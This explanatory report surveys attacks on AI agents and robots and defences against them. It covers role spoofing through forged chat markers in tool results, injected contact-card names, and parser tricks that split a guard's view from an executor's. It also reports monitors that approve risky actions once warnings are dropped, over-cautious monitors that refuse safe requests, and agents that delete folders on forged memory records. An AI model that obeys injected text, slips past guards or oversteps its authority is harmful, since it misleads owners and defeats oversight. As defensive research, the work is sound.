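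A scale can't distinguish between two books of the same weight, and someone has to buy, mount and calibrate each extra sensor. Sensors also fail. When the scale and the arm disagree, the sealing machine can detect the conflict but can't determine which of them is right, so it has to stop and wait for a person. A third sensor would allow a majority vote but add to the cost.

A second camera would probably just read the same text on a hostile label. Different kinds of sensors are more useful against false signals. For example, a robot might check its GPS position against the distance its wheels have rolled, though wheels slip and small errors add up.

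#### Physical consistency checks

Consistency checks need no new hardware, but a careful forger can pass them, as the four detectors showed. Strict checks also stop honest robots. In their survey, Liu and colleagues warn that overly cautious monitors can cause frequent false stops, and that large models may be too slow to supervise fast movements. They suggest running quick geometric checks in every control cycle and having a model run slower checks less often, or when something looks unusual.

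The attack on the arm also gives false readings to any monitor that uses the same telemetry. The monitor might check every movement against the safety rules and approve them all, because it is checking the simulated arm.

#### Limits on what a label may order

None of the four remedies gives much protection against a hostile label, because the label really is there. Dorzhiev tried a filter that searched incoming text for suspicious patterns and sent doubtful cases to a second language model. It stopped all the known attacks. Of 570 trials with disguised versions, 58 got through, all from two of the 19 disguises. The pattern search had flagged nothing in those 58 trials, so the text was never sent to the second model.

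Much of the filter's success came from blocking any text that named both zones. It raised no false alarms on 20 harmless commands, but each named only one zone. It would have blocked an ordinary request to take a box from zone A to zone B. The filter also did not inspect the LiDAR channel.

Limiting what each source of input can control would be more reliable than searching for bad wording. The robot could use text in the scene to identify what is in a box, but only an authenticated command from the owner could set the robot's destination. Ordinary code could enforce this by keeping the destination out of the model's control. The robot could then no longer follow a legitimate sign that redirects it around a wet floor, and a false label could still make it pick up the wrong box.

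### How little research covers the middleware

The survey by Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks on robots and other physical agents that use large AI models, and 61 records of defences, up to 15 August 2026. Only 6 of the attack records and 2 of the defence records cover middleware, networks and external services, while 29 attack records cover perception and sensors, and 46 defence records cover the point where a model's decision becomes an action. A record can count in several categories.

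According to the survey, these figures measure researchers' attention, not the risk to deployed robots. The survey also left out much conventional work on robot security, so the figures understate what engineers know about protecting ROS 2 in general. The figures do suggest that few people have studied what happens when a large model relies on a message that the middleware delivered with valid protection.

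One of the two defences checks that commands have the correct structure, and the other looks for signs that somebody is intercepting a military robot's network traffic. Neither is likely to have caught the Franka arm's false readings, because they had the correct structure and crossed the network without interference.

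## Tool output that passes for the user

In role spoofing, text from a low-trust source makes the model treat it as coming from a higher-trust role, usually the user. For example, an agent may act on an email as if its owner had written it, even when the email arrived unaltered, from a verified source and with the correct label. MACs and signatures can't prevent this because it happens inside the model's context.

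### From a list of messages to one stream of tokens

The agent program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user, assistant or tool). The model reads a single sequence of tokens instead, so the software that runs the model has to convert the list:

1. A chat template, a set of formatting rules for that model, joins the messages into one text. For each message it typically writes an opening marker, the name of the role, the content and a closing marker.
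2. The tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in the model's vocabulary. Each marker becomes a single special token, whose number the vocabulary reserves for that purpose.
3. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and works with the vectors from then on.

Suppose a stranger sends Mill Lane Books an email containing the exact characters of an opening marker. The tokenizer should split them into several ordinary tokens, because they come from a message's content and not from the template. The typed marker looks the same as a real one in the log, but the model receives different token IDs. Outside text therefore cannot contain a real special token.

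This guarantee depends on the software's settings. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that vLLM, a common program for running open models, converted such characters in tool results into the real special token.

Where the guarantee holds, the program can identify the source of every passage, and the model has enough information to do the same. The model only has to find the most recent real opening marker and read the role name after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) proves that a two-layer model can follow this rule, but its experiments show that much larger models often don't.

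### A second conversation inside an email

The attack puts a fake conversation inside a tool result. The stranger's email appears to end halfway down, then the agent seems to reply, and the owner seems to ask the agent to pay a bill. All the fake markers are ordinary tokens, so a model that followed the rule would see one long email.

A model may refuse a harmful request whoever makes it, and such a refusal doesn't show that it recognised the impostor. Edelman and colleagues therefore compared each model's response to the forged request with its response to a real one:

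ratio = (share of tasks carried out when injected) / (share carried out when the user asks)

The first experiment used the workspace part of AgentDojo, a published benchmark for attacks on agents. For each model, it used more than a hundred random pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. In the control runs, the user asked for both tasks. In the attack runs, the user asked only for the user's task, and the attacker's task arrived in a tool result.

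| Model | Ratio | Tool result asks | User asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |

The ratio for Claude Opus 5 is slightly above 100 per cent, which would mean that it obeyed the impostor slightly more often than the user, but the difference is within the margin of error. Opus 5 still carried out fewer than a third of the injected tasks, because it seldom carried out these tasks even for the user. It remained cautious about suspicious requests under attack, but that would do little to protect Mill Lane Books if the impostor asked for something the owner asks for every week.

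The second test bed had 24 such everyday requests, involving bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control, and any of them could be the user's or the attacker's. Each required the agent to read something with one tool and then act with another. The attack succeeded in every run against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, in 98.8 per cent of runs against Claude Sonnet 5 and in 98.5 per cent against Gemini 3.5 Flash. It succeeded less often against Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 72.5 per cent of runs, but that model's ratio on AgentDojo suggests that this resistance doesn't carry over to other settings.

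These results rest on the permissive assumption that the attacker's text enters the tool result exactly as written, without escaping or filtering. Many tools, including AgentDojo's in its default settings, escape text by replacing characters such as quotation marks and line breaks with codes, so that the text cannot appear to break out of its field.

Edelman and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. In the default YAML format, the attack had a success ratio of 86.6 per cent against GPT-5.4 and failed against Opus 5. When they changed the tool output to JSON and escaped the quotation marks and line breaks, the ratios were 82.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 83.6 per cent for Opus 5. Escaping in the tool's output format therefore gave some protection, but changing the format was enough to undo Opus 5's resistance.

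### How a model decides who is speaking

Several months earlier, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) had argued in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify a speaker mainly by style. To test this, they trained a linear probe to measure which role a model internally assigns to a passage. The probe is a simple classifier that predicts the role from a weighted sum of the model's internal values at each token. For training data, they wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles in turn: system, user, tool, the model's answer and the model's private reasoning. Because the wording was the same for every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

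When Ye and colleagues applied the probe to a real conversation, however, it also responded to style. In a short exchange about gardening with the model gpt-oss-20b, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85 per cent probability of being reasoning. The average was 83 per cent without any markers and 85 per cent when they marked the entire conversation as the user's. In four open models, text that sounded like a user kept a 76 to 88 per cent probability of being user text when it was marked as tool output.

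The probe's readings also predicted which attacks would succeed. Ye and colleagues hid the same command, to upload a secret file, in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They tried 212 different wordings around the command, some of which stated that it came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time in the group that the probe scored as least like user text and 70 per cent in the group scored as most like it. The relationship held even among wordings that claimed the same role, so the claim alone doesn't explain it.

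An attacker can also imitate a model's own reasoning, which the model is designed to trust. Ye and colleagues gave six models a web page containing a command to upload a file. Five models obeyed in 0 to 2 per cent of attempts, and gpt-oss-20b obeyed in 26 per cent. When the page also contained forged reasoning that justified the command, the rates rose to 56 to 70 per cent. In a related test with harmful questions in a chat, the attack's success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent when the forged reasoning was reworded to keep its argument but remove the model's usual style.

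Edelman and colleagues agree that models use style but found that apparent structure matters too. To separate the two, they showed models a finished conversation and asked whether a short passage in it came from a tool. In one version, they put several real messages of different kinds inside a single message, so the content was misleading but nothing imitated a marker. In the other, they filled the messages with random web text, which gives no clue to the speaker, and added imitation markers.

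Different cues misled different models. Imitation markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. Misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often than markers did. The results varied with the wording of the question, so they are weak evidence about how any one model behaves in general. They do suggest that the full attack works so well because it supplies both cues.

### Training against one cue

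During ordinary training, the cues to the speaker's role all agree. A message that sounds like the user's also has the user's markers around it. A model can therefore get every training example right while using a rule that an attacker can exploit.

Edelman and colleagues studied how this happens with tiny models that had two layers and an artificial language. User messages and tool messages drew their words from different distributions, and the model had to respond differently to each. Training had three stages:

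1. In the first, 90 per cent of conversations had no markers at all, and the rest had markers made of ordinary tokens. This imitated a model's early training on web text.
2. In the second, every message had real special tokens around it, as in a chat template.
3. In the third, half the conversations contained a message with the wrong role's content, and the model had to respond according to the true role.

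After the second stage, misleading content fooled the model but imitation markers alone did not. After the third, misleading content alone no longer fooled it, but imitation markers did. The full attack, with both cues, still worked nearly as well as before. The model had learned to look for markers instead of content, but not to tell real markers from imitations. It could not have learned the difference in the second or third stage, because neither included imitation markers.

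They then fine-tuned (trained further) two copies of a real model, Qwen3.5-27B, to identify who sent a passage. The table shows how often each version answered correctly on attacks it had not seen in training.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Trained against misleading content | Trained against imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
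| Markers imitating Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Markers imitating other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

This supports only part of the toy result. Training against one cue gave little or no protection from the other, though training against misleading content helped a little with some imitation markers. The experiment could not show that the trained model relied more on the second cue, because the original model already got every such case wrong. Edelman and colleagues did not report a version trained against both attacks, which might resist both. They accept that future models may learn to resist the attacks they tested, but expect that more sophisticated attacks could still succeed.

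Ye and colleagues similarly argue that commercial models resist known attacks largely by recognising familiar patterns. This could explain why GPT-5 hardly ever obeyed a tool result posing as the user in MCP Security Bench, while GPT-5.4 obeyed the forged conversations in the everyday tasks every time. However, the models and tests differ, so other explanations are possible.

### Keeping real markers out

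The most basic remedy is to make sure that outside text never produces a special token. Zhan and colleagues measured how much this helps. They gave four open models the same forged text in two forms, once with the markers as real special tokens and once with the markers split into ordinary ones. Splitting makes the text longer in tokens, which might itself disturb the model, so they also ran a control that kept the special tokens and split an equal number of extra tokens out of ordinary words. The effect of the special tokens is then

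Δ = (success with special tokens and extra splits) − (success with split markers)

For GLM-4.5, this is 71.1 − 11.1, or 60 percentage points. The extra tokens made almost no difference by themselves.

The table gives success rates for attacks in which a tool result contains an instruction to call a harmful tool. For the last column, the researchers searched more than a hundred alternative spellings of the markers for one that still worked after splitting.

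| Model | Real special tokens | Markers split | Role names in plain words | Best alternative spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 72.6% |

Splitting the markers stopped most of the attacks on three of the four models. It had little effect on Qwen3-8B because the model inferred the forged turn from the text while reasoning. Turning off reasoning reduced the attack success rate with split markers to 35.8 per cent.

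An attacker who searches for another spelling can recover most of the loss. On Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS, the best spelling replaced each marker with an ordinary token whose vector was close to the marker's. The search is easiest for an attacker who can look up the vectors in a copy of the model. Zhan and colleagues did not study hosted services that accept only text.

Zhan and colleagues' success rates for split markers also look low beside the 95 per cent or more that Edelman and colleagues achieved on newer commercial models, also without real special tokens. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models, tasks and forged text. But Zhan and colleagues used one fixed forgery for each model in their main tests, and a better one might have succeeded more often with split markers.

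The usual setting for splitting markers also misses some, because it applies only to tokens that the model's configuration declares special. Many configurations list the markers around tool calls and tool results as ordinary additions to the vocabulary. Zhan and colleagues found 67 distinct tokenizer configurations among the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In 33 of these configurations, covering 255 models, the setting left some tool or reasoning markers intact. A stranger's email could then contain a real marker that ends the tool result and another that starts a new one. This forgery was weaker than a false system message, but its success rate was 9.4 to 19.9 percentage points higher with real tool markers than with split ones.

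To close the gap, Zhan and colleagues propose tokenizing trusted and untrusted text separately, with a tokenizer for untrusted text that cannot produce any reserved number. This requires no training and left the tokens of 545 normal AgentDojo tool results unchanged. It is worth doing for any open model that a company runs itself, but it only restores the guarantee that special tokens were supposed to provide, and imitations can still fool the model.

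### Marking every token

A marker at the start of a message affects only one position in the stream, and the model has to carry the information forward to everything that follows. Researchers have proposed attaching the role to every token instead. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a second vector to each token's usual one:

input vector = vector for the token + vector for its role

The roles are system, user, data and output. The program supplies them separately from the text, so a stranger can't change the role by typing anything. *ASIDE* (2025) uses the usual vector for a token in an instruction and a rotated version of it for the same token in data. The rotation is fixed in advance rather than learned. Every word of the stranger's email would reach the model as a different vector from the same word in the owner's request.

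*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for doing this. Markers belong to the same vocabulary as the text, so an attacker who can write them can reproduce their vectors exactly. A token's position shows where it is in the stream, not who wrote it. The paper concludes that each token needs a provenance tag that users can't write and no layer of the model can change. Its claim about markers is too broad, because a tokenizer can prevent outside text from being encoded as special tokens. However, the embedding neighbours found by Zhan and colleagues show that an attacker may not need an exact copy.

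*Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) gives the model several parallel streams of tokens, so it can read from some while writing to others. The paper reports that this separation makes models more resistant to prompt injection. A stranger's email could imitate the owner's style, but it would still be in a different stream from the owner's messages.

Both approaches give the model a reliable record of who sent each token, but the model must still learn to rely on it. If the role vector and the style of the text agree throughout training, the model gets no more reason to rely on the vector than it had to rely on real markers. Edelman and colleagues point out that studies of role embeddings and separate streams report better resistance to injection but have not tested forged special tokens. Only whoever trains the model can make either change, so a customer such as Mill Lane Books could not add it to a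 model it rents.

The program also cannot label text correctly if the owner copies the stranger's email into a request, because every token then carries the user's role even though the stranger wrote most of them.

### Comparing the model's view with the truth

The program has a record of each message's true role, so it can detect role spoofing if it can determine which role the model assigned. Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model whether a quoted passage came from the user. This worked until they added a line to the forged text instructing the model to attribute everything to a tool.

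They then trained linear probes to predict, from the model's internal values, whether each token belonged to a tool result. If a probe classifies any part of a tool result as non-tool text, the program flags the whole result. The table shows the share of tool results each method flagged, with 1,000 conversations per row.

| Tool result | Gemma 4 31B, asked | Gemma 4 31B, probe | Qwen3.5-27B, asked | Qwen3.5-27B, probe |
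|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Forged conversation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forged conversation with the extra line | 0% | 100% | 25% | 100% |

Edelman and colleagues trained the probes without any examples of attacks, using conversations with a real chat template but random tokens for content. To their surprise, this worked better than using meaningful text. In a broader test with several kinds of role spoofing, the probes could detect more than 99 per cent of attacks without flagging any harmless messages. They outperformed both probes trained on examples of injections and the best of more than a hundred versions based on the method of Ye and colleagues. They also add very little computing time, since the model has already produced the values they read.

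For the table, the researchers set the alarm threshold to a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent on their test data. At that rate, an agent that reads 500 harmless tool results a day would raise a false alarm about every other day. Even with no false alarms in 1,000 harmless conversations, the true rate could be as high as 0.4 per cent, or two false alarms a day. The 99 per cent figure leaves out attacks that failed to fool the model in any of eight attempts. This is reasonable for a safeguard, because those attacks did no harm, but the figure doesn't apply to every attempt.

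The researchers did not test the probe against text designed to fool it. Their results come from two open models of about 30 billion parameters. Running a probe requires access to a model's internal values, which only the provider has if the model is rented. Edelman and colleagues note that Anthropic already describes using linear probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5, though these detect injections in general rather than a mismatch between roles.

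An independent test of an older kind of role probe was less encouraging. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), who work for the security company Operant AI, compared five ways of detecting prompt injection from a model's internal values. They measured each method by the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A role probe adapted from the work of Ye and colleagues reached 0.71 on a Qwen model and 0.77 on a Gemma model, and 0.82 and 0.80 on successful attacks alone. The best method for successful attacks, which measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's task, reached 0.95 and 0.89.

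Gupta and Tembey's result is consistent with the near-perfect ones, because they measured how closely a passage resembled the system's messages, not the user's, and many of their attacks did not depend on a false role. It does show that a role probe is a poor general detector of prompt injection. If Harbour Print's genuine invoice included a note asking for the publisher's ledger, the model might correctly recognise the note as tool text and obey it anyway. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their probes would not detect this.

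### Hashes that the model cannot check

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a security framework for agents that puts a form of authentication into the context. The framework wraps each user message and tool result in tags that contain a short hash, which code computes from the message's origin, content and metadata. Code can check the hash before the model processes the message, and reject the message if the hash doesn't match.

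That check can detect a change made after the code added the tag, for example while the message sat in a database. Neelou and colleagues compare the scheme to signing requests with HMAC, but they do not specify a secret key or a hash function. Without a key, the hash protects no better than a plain checksum. If the scheme does use a key, the eight hexadecimal digits in their examples form a 32-bit tag, which a random guess matches about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

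The model can't perform this check because it receives the tag and the hash as ordinary text and has no key. If the stranger's email contained a fake user-message tag with eight invented digits, the email as a whole could still have a valid hash, because the code would have included the fake tag when computing the hash. Code could remove fake tags from outside text before adding its own, but the paper doesn't describe that step. The sender metadata envelope proposed after the attack on Ash has the same weakness if a stranger can imitate it.

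A2AS also adds instructions on how the model should treat the tags. In the paper's example, they describe everything in user and tool tags as external and untrusted, and tell the model not to follow instructions from tools by default. The owner's request is also in user tags, so the model has to obey text in user tags and ignore commands in tool tags. Role spoofing attacks this distinction, and the hash doesn't help the model make it.

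Neelou and colleagues write that such instructions greatly reduce successful attacks, but they report no measurements of their own. They concede that models may interpret the instructions differently and that small models may not reason well enough to apply them.

One of their examples closely resembles Mill Lane's situation. An invoice contains a hidden instruction to replace the supplier's account number with the attacker's. In the proposed defence, the hashes provide a record for later investigation. Tags mark the invoice as outside text, written instructions warn the model about it, and a policy calls for human confirmation of sensitive details such as account numbers. These three measures depend on the model applying them correctly. The remaining measure withdraws the agent's permission to schedule or approve payments. Code outside the model can enforce this even if the model mistakes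 the attacker's words for the owner's.

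## Checks that are lost between components

Before OpenClaw version 2026.4.23, a stranger could hide instructions in an owner's message to the agent by giving a contact card a very long name. Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* describes the attack. The stranger sends the owner a contact through WhatsApp, and the owner forwards it to the agent, perhaps asking it to look the person up. The screen shows only the first few characters of the name, and the rest is an instruction to download and run a program.

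A contact card keeps the name and the number in separate fields. OpenClaw joined them into one string, put angle brackets around it and placed it in the prompt with the owner's words. A name can also contain angle brackets, so the brackets did not reliably show the model where the name ended. vCard contact files and the labels on shared map locations had the same weakness. OpenClaw marked text it fetched from the web as untrusted, but it did not mark these fields.

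Imperva tested the attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro with a harmless program that created an empty file. The model ran the program when the instruction came in a contact, a vCard or a location label, but not when it was hidden in an image. Imperva suspects this is because models have seen many image attacks in training and few of the other kinds. It did not test this explanation, and it does not report how many attempts it made.

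Authenticating the sender would not have helped, because the owner did send the message. Part of it was a stranger's text, and OpenClaw had discarded the record of which part. Version 2026.4.23 moves the three kinds of field out of the prompt's main text and into structured metadata marked as untrusted, but the model still has to treat them as untrusted.

The mistake is easy to repeat. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-24764 Detail*, OpenClaw versions up to 2026.2.2 could put a Slack channel's topic and description into the system prompt. Imperva saw similar patterns in other, unnamed assistants and notes that no standard governs how programs present contacts and locations to a model.

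### A warning that a summary leaves out

An agent can lose the same kind of information when it rewrites a message. For example, a letter to Mill Lane Books might claim that the owner has approved a new account number for Harbour Print. The agent that reads the letter passes the claim on and adds that nobody has verified it. If a summary keeps the claim and drops the warning, the payment agent reads only that the owner has approved the change.

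In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) measured how much such a warning matters. The study used 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor access to company data, each acceptable only with real authorisation. A monitor (a model that approves or refuses actions) saw each action with a claim that it was authorised. The claim was either marked as unverified and attributed to another agent, marked as verified, or left unmarked. The table shows approval rates for five of the eleven monitors.

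| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Bare claim | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These monitors treated a bare claim almost exactly like a verified one. Losing the warning raised Qwen2.5 14B's approval rate from 8.9% to 97.5%, an increase of 88.6 percentage points. Six monitors, including Mistral 7B, approved most of the risky actions even with the warning, so losing it could not raise their approval rates by as much.

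The warning can disappear even without an attacker. Hu had five models summarise claims marked with a warning and five compress them into notes for an agent's memory. The summaries lost the warning's meaning in 10 to 13 per cent of cases, and the memory notes lost it in 36 to 90 per cent, depending on the model. When Hu joined a summariser, a memory and a monitor into one chain, approval of risky actions rose from 0–5 per cent to 57–81 per cent.

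A better summariser kept the words of the warning in 98 per cent of cases, up from 59 per cent, but approval of risky actions stayed at 43 to 48 per cent. In the examples Hu examined, the summary stated the authorisation first and moved the caveat to the end, where it was no longer clear that it referred to the claim.

The warning also led the three monitors in the chain to refuse 47 to 100 per cent of 16 safe requests, whereas they refused none without it. It had made them more cautious in general, not better at telling safe requests from risky ones. Hu also instructed monitors to accept only verified authorisation. This removed the effect of the missing warning in two models, increased it in another, and made Llama refuse many legitimate requests.

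Most of these monitors are small models, and a stronger model might track caveats better. Hu recommends storing the verification status in a structured field attached to the claim, which code can copy without rephrasing, but did not build such a system.

### One call with two readings

A check on structured data can still fail if two programs interpret the data differently. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) examines this problem between a guard, which approves or denies each tool call, and an executor, which carries it out. Both receive the call as JSON. The JSON standard recommends unique field names but doesn't require them, so some programs use the first copy of a repeated field and others use the last. Some also treat field names that differ only in capitalization as the same.

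A dishonest router can use this to get around an account check on Mill Lane's payment tool. The router adds a second account field that contains a stranger's account number and whose name differs from the real field's only in a capital letter. The guard reads Harbour Print's number and approves the payment, but the payment tool reads the stranger's number and sends the money there. The log records a payment to Harbour Print. A MAC on the call between the guard and the payment tool would not reveal the problem, because both receive the same bytes.

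Such disagreements are common. The researchers compared 55 pairs of deployed parsers (the code that turns text into data) on 22 inputs with repeated or disguised field names, and 43 of the pairs read at least one input differently. Two official MCP software kits agreed on all 22, but on another set of inputs, mostly very large numbers, one kit accepted 21 of 22 inputs that the other rejected.

A disagreement can do harm only if a guard's decision depends on it, so Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz built three complete attacks. One cancelled another customer's airline booking in a benchmark's test data, one passed a command to the computer through a field the tool's definition didn't mention, and one created a file whose name the guard was supposed to block. Each time, the log contained only the approved call. The researchers wrote the guards' rules themselves and fed the altered calls straight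 to the guards, so the attacks show what a well-placed router could do but don't measure how often anyone does it.

An attacker who can only write text that the agent reads has less power. None of the ten models tested put a repeated or disguised field into the call itself, but they did copy such fields into text inside an argument, and some tools parse that text later. In a replay of 84 of these copies, the guard and the executor read 82 differently.

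A simpler method is for a hostile tool server to copy a well-known tool's definition, add one field, and supply a note explaining what belongs there. The model filled the field with the name of the user's workstation in 29 of 30 trials, and in 23 of 30 when the user's request was worded more neutrally. The guard had a copy of the genuine definition, but that definition did not forbid extra fields, so the guard approved the calls and left the added field out of its log.

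Checking calls more strictly against the tool's definition hardly helped. With one guard and executor, 361 of 7,412 crafted inputs ran the attacker's action without any defence and 352 did so with strict validation. The design that stopped all of them works in four steps:

1. A program parses the call once, including any argument marked as containing JSON.
2. It keeps only the fields in the approved definition and fills in the default values.
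3. The guard checks the resulting object.
4. The executor runs that same object. If it has to cross a network, it travels in a standard form with a MAC over the call and its ID.

The design blocked none of 1,120 normal calls. However, it requires the makers of guards and executors to cooperate, and somebody has to mark the arguments that contain JSON. None of the tool definitions the researchers saw had such markings. Until those requirements are met, logging what the executor received would at least expose an attack afterwards.

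### The confused deputy

Programs were losing track of whose request they were serving long before language models existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own system directory, which contained the company's billing records.

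A user who lacked permission to write to a billing file told a compiler to put its output there. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because it checked only whether the compiler could write to the file, not on whose behalf it was writing. Lecture slides titled *The Confused Deputy* explain that the compiler had two sources of authority, its own and the user's.

Adding a check to the compiler would not have been easy, because users had good reasons to name files in other directories, and the system directory had not yet been named when programmers wrote the compiler's output code. The incident convinced Hardy that systems need capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify a resource and grant permission to use it. If the user had needed to supply a capability for the output file, the attack would have failed, because the user had none for the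 billing file.

An agent authorized to make payments has the same problem as the compiler. The bank finds the agent's credentials valid whether the payment request came from the agent's owner or from a sentence in a supplier's email.

### Four agents and one signing key

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested how far a bad approval travels when something like a capability stands in its way. A Supervisor, which is ordinary code, passes each task to a Researcher, then to a Validator that approves or refuses it, then to an Executor that carries it out. The Researcher and the Validator both use the model Gemma 4 31B. The Executor acts only if two checks succeed:

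execute = (valid token for this task) AND (policy allows this action on this resource)

The token is a MAC tied to the task and its scope, and it works only once. The policy is separate code that decides based on the proposed action, without reading anything the agents wrote. The Executor can change a sandboxed database of 1,000 email records, so the researchers could measure actual effects instead of intentions.

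The experiments covered two attacks on 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe. In one, a compromised routine replaced the Validator, forged its approval and signed a valid token with the stolen key. In the other, the Researcher retrieved a document that falsely claimed the task already had approval. The experiments also included a filter that used another call to the same model to remove such claims before they reached the Validator.

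| Attack | Protection | Unsafe tasks wrongly approved | Unsafe tasks carried out | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged approval | None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged approval | Token and policy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| False claim in a document | None | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| False claim in a document | Token and policy | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| False claim in a document | Token, policy and filter | 4.2% | 0% | 7.4% |

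Only the policy protected against the forged approval. In a smaller test of each check by itself, the policy stopped every unsafe task, while the token stopped none because the attacker had the key. Safin and colleagues conclude that a signature "authorizes provenance, not permission". The token should still stop an attacker who lacks the key, but they did not test that case. The sandbox also stopped no actions. It confined the damage to test data, which it could not do for a real bank payment.

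The false claim caused a different problem, because it was so blatant that the Validator blocked about half of the legitimate tasks. (The drop in this share from 59.3 to 49.1 per cent is chance variation, since the token and the policy can only block tasks, not unblock them.) Filtering out the claim let most of these tasks through. The Validator then approved unsafe tasks in 3 of 72 trials (4.2 per cent), and the policy stopped those.

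The zeros in the table show that the code enforced its policy, but they don't show that the policy was right. The main version copied the labels that the researchers used for grading. A hand-written list of permitted actions gave the same result without access to the labels, but the same team had written both the list and the labels. A business has no such labels to copy, and an error in its policy would let an unsafe action through.

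### The same deletions under three scoring rules

Small choices in an experiment change how often a model makes the right decision without such a policy, so the rate is hard to estimate. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, studied agents that find two conflicting records in their memory. A genuine record tells the agent to preserve a project folder, while a forged one claims authority and orders a clean-up. Leong tried 50 wordings of the forged record on 29 endpoints (services that run a named model) and obtained 14,294 valid trials.

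| What counts as a deletion | Average across endpoints | Endpoints above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| A delete call whose folder path includes the protected folder's path | 1.21% | 4 |
| A delete call that covers the protected folder, including calls on a folder that contains it | 12.9% | 13 |
| Any delete call | 20.2% | 16 |

The gap arises because none of the forged records named a folder, so the models had to choose one. They mostly chose the folder above the protected one. Leong had fixed the narrowest rule before collecting the data, and that rule counted those calls as no deletion.

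The paper's first version, from August 2026, reported only the 1.21 per cent figure. The corrected version of 20 October includes a warning not to cite the first for its headline results. The 12.9 per cent figure is a better guide to the harm, since deleting a folder normally deletes its contents. But Leong chose that rule after seeing the data, and the deletions were simulated.

The system prompt also made a large difference, at least for some models. With one fixed attack message, o4-mini called the delete tool in 96 per cent of trials when the system prompt did not prohibit deletion and in 40.5 per cent when it did. With newly written messages, it never called the tool under either prompt. The user's request changed along with the system prompt, so the prompt may not account for the whole drop.

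In one message format, Gemini 3 Flash Preview made no deletions under attack, but it also made none in 50 trials where the owner had authorised them, so zero deletions does not always mean the model resisted the attack.

### What code can guarantee

Leong also built a gate that does not depend on the model's judgement. It checks a MAC on every memory record before the record reaches the model, and it checks every delete call against a token that names the permitted folder and is never shown to the model. The test had 1,350 trials with three models and real files in a sandbox.

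The gate rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed and unsigned records. It also denied all 83 attempts to delete something outside the permitted folder. In 34 of those, the path appeared to be inside the folder but led outside it through a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another location. A check that compared only the text of the path would have allowed all 34.

These checks follow fixed rules, so the trials test whether the code works, not how it would fare against an inventive attacker. If it works, the key stays secret and every call passes through the gate, three properties hold whatever the model does:

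- Records enter the context only if a key holder signed them, nobody has changed them since, and they are not replays.
- Privileged calls run only with a valid token.
- Calls affect only the resources that the token covers.

None of the listed checks covers whether the owner wants a particular deletion. In 42 trials, a properly signed record carried a stranger's request to delete files inside the permitted folder, and the deletion went ahead in 31. This is a confused deputy problem, because a trusted program had signed text that it had only collected from outside.

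### Training the model or limiting what it can do

Some researchers want to train models to prioritize system prompts over user messages, and user messages over web pages. Leong credits this idea, known as the instruction hierarchy, to Wallace and colleagues. Others want code outside the model to maintain the source labels and permissions. HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* argues that a model cannot control access once untrusted text is in its context.

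An important advantage of training is that a model can consider what a request means. It might notice that a particular deletion makes no sense, while a token for the permitted folder applies equally to every deletion there. Some models are also hard to fool. Anthropic's models made no delete calls in more than 2,400 of Leong's trials with openly authoritative forged records, and Claude Sonnet 5 withstood 900 queries from an automated attacker that adapted its wording.

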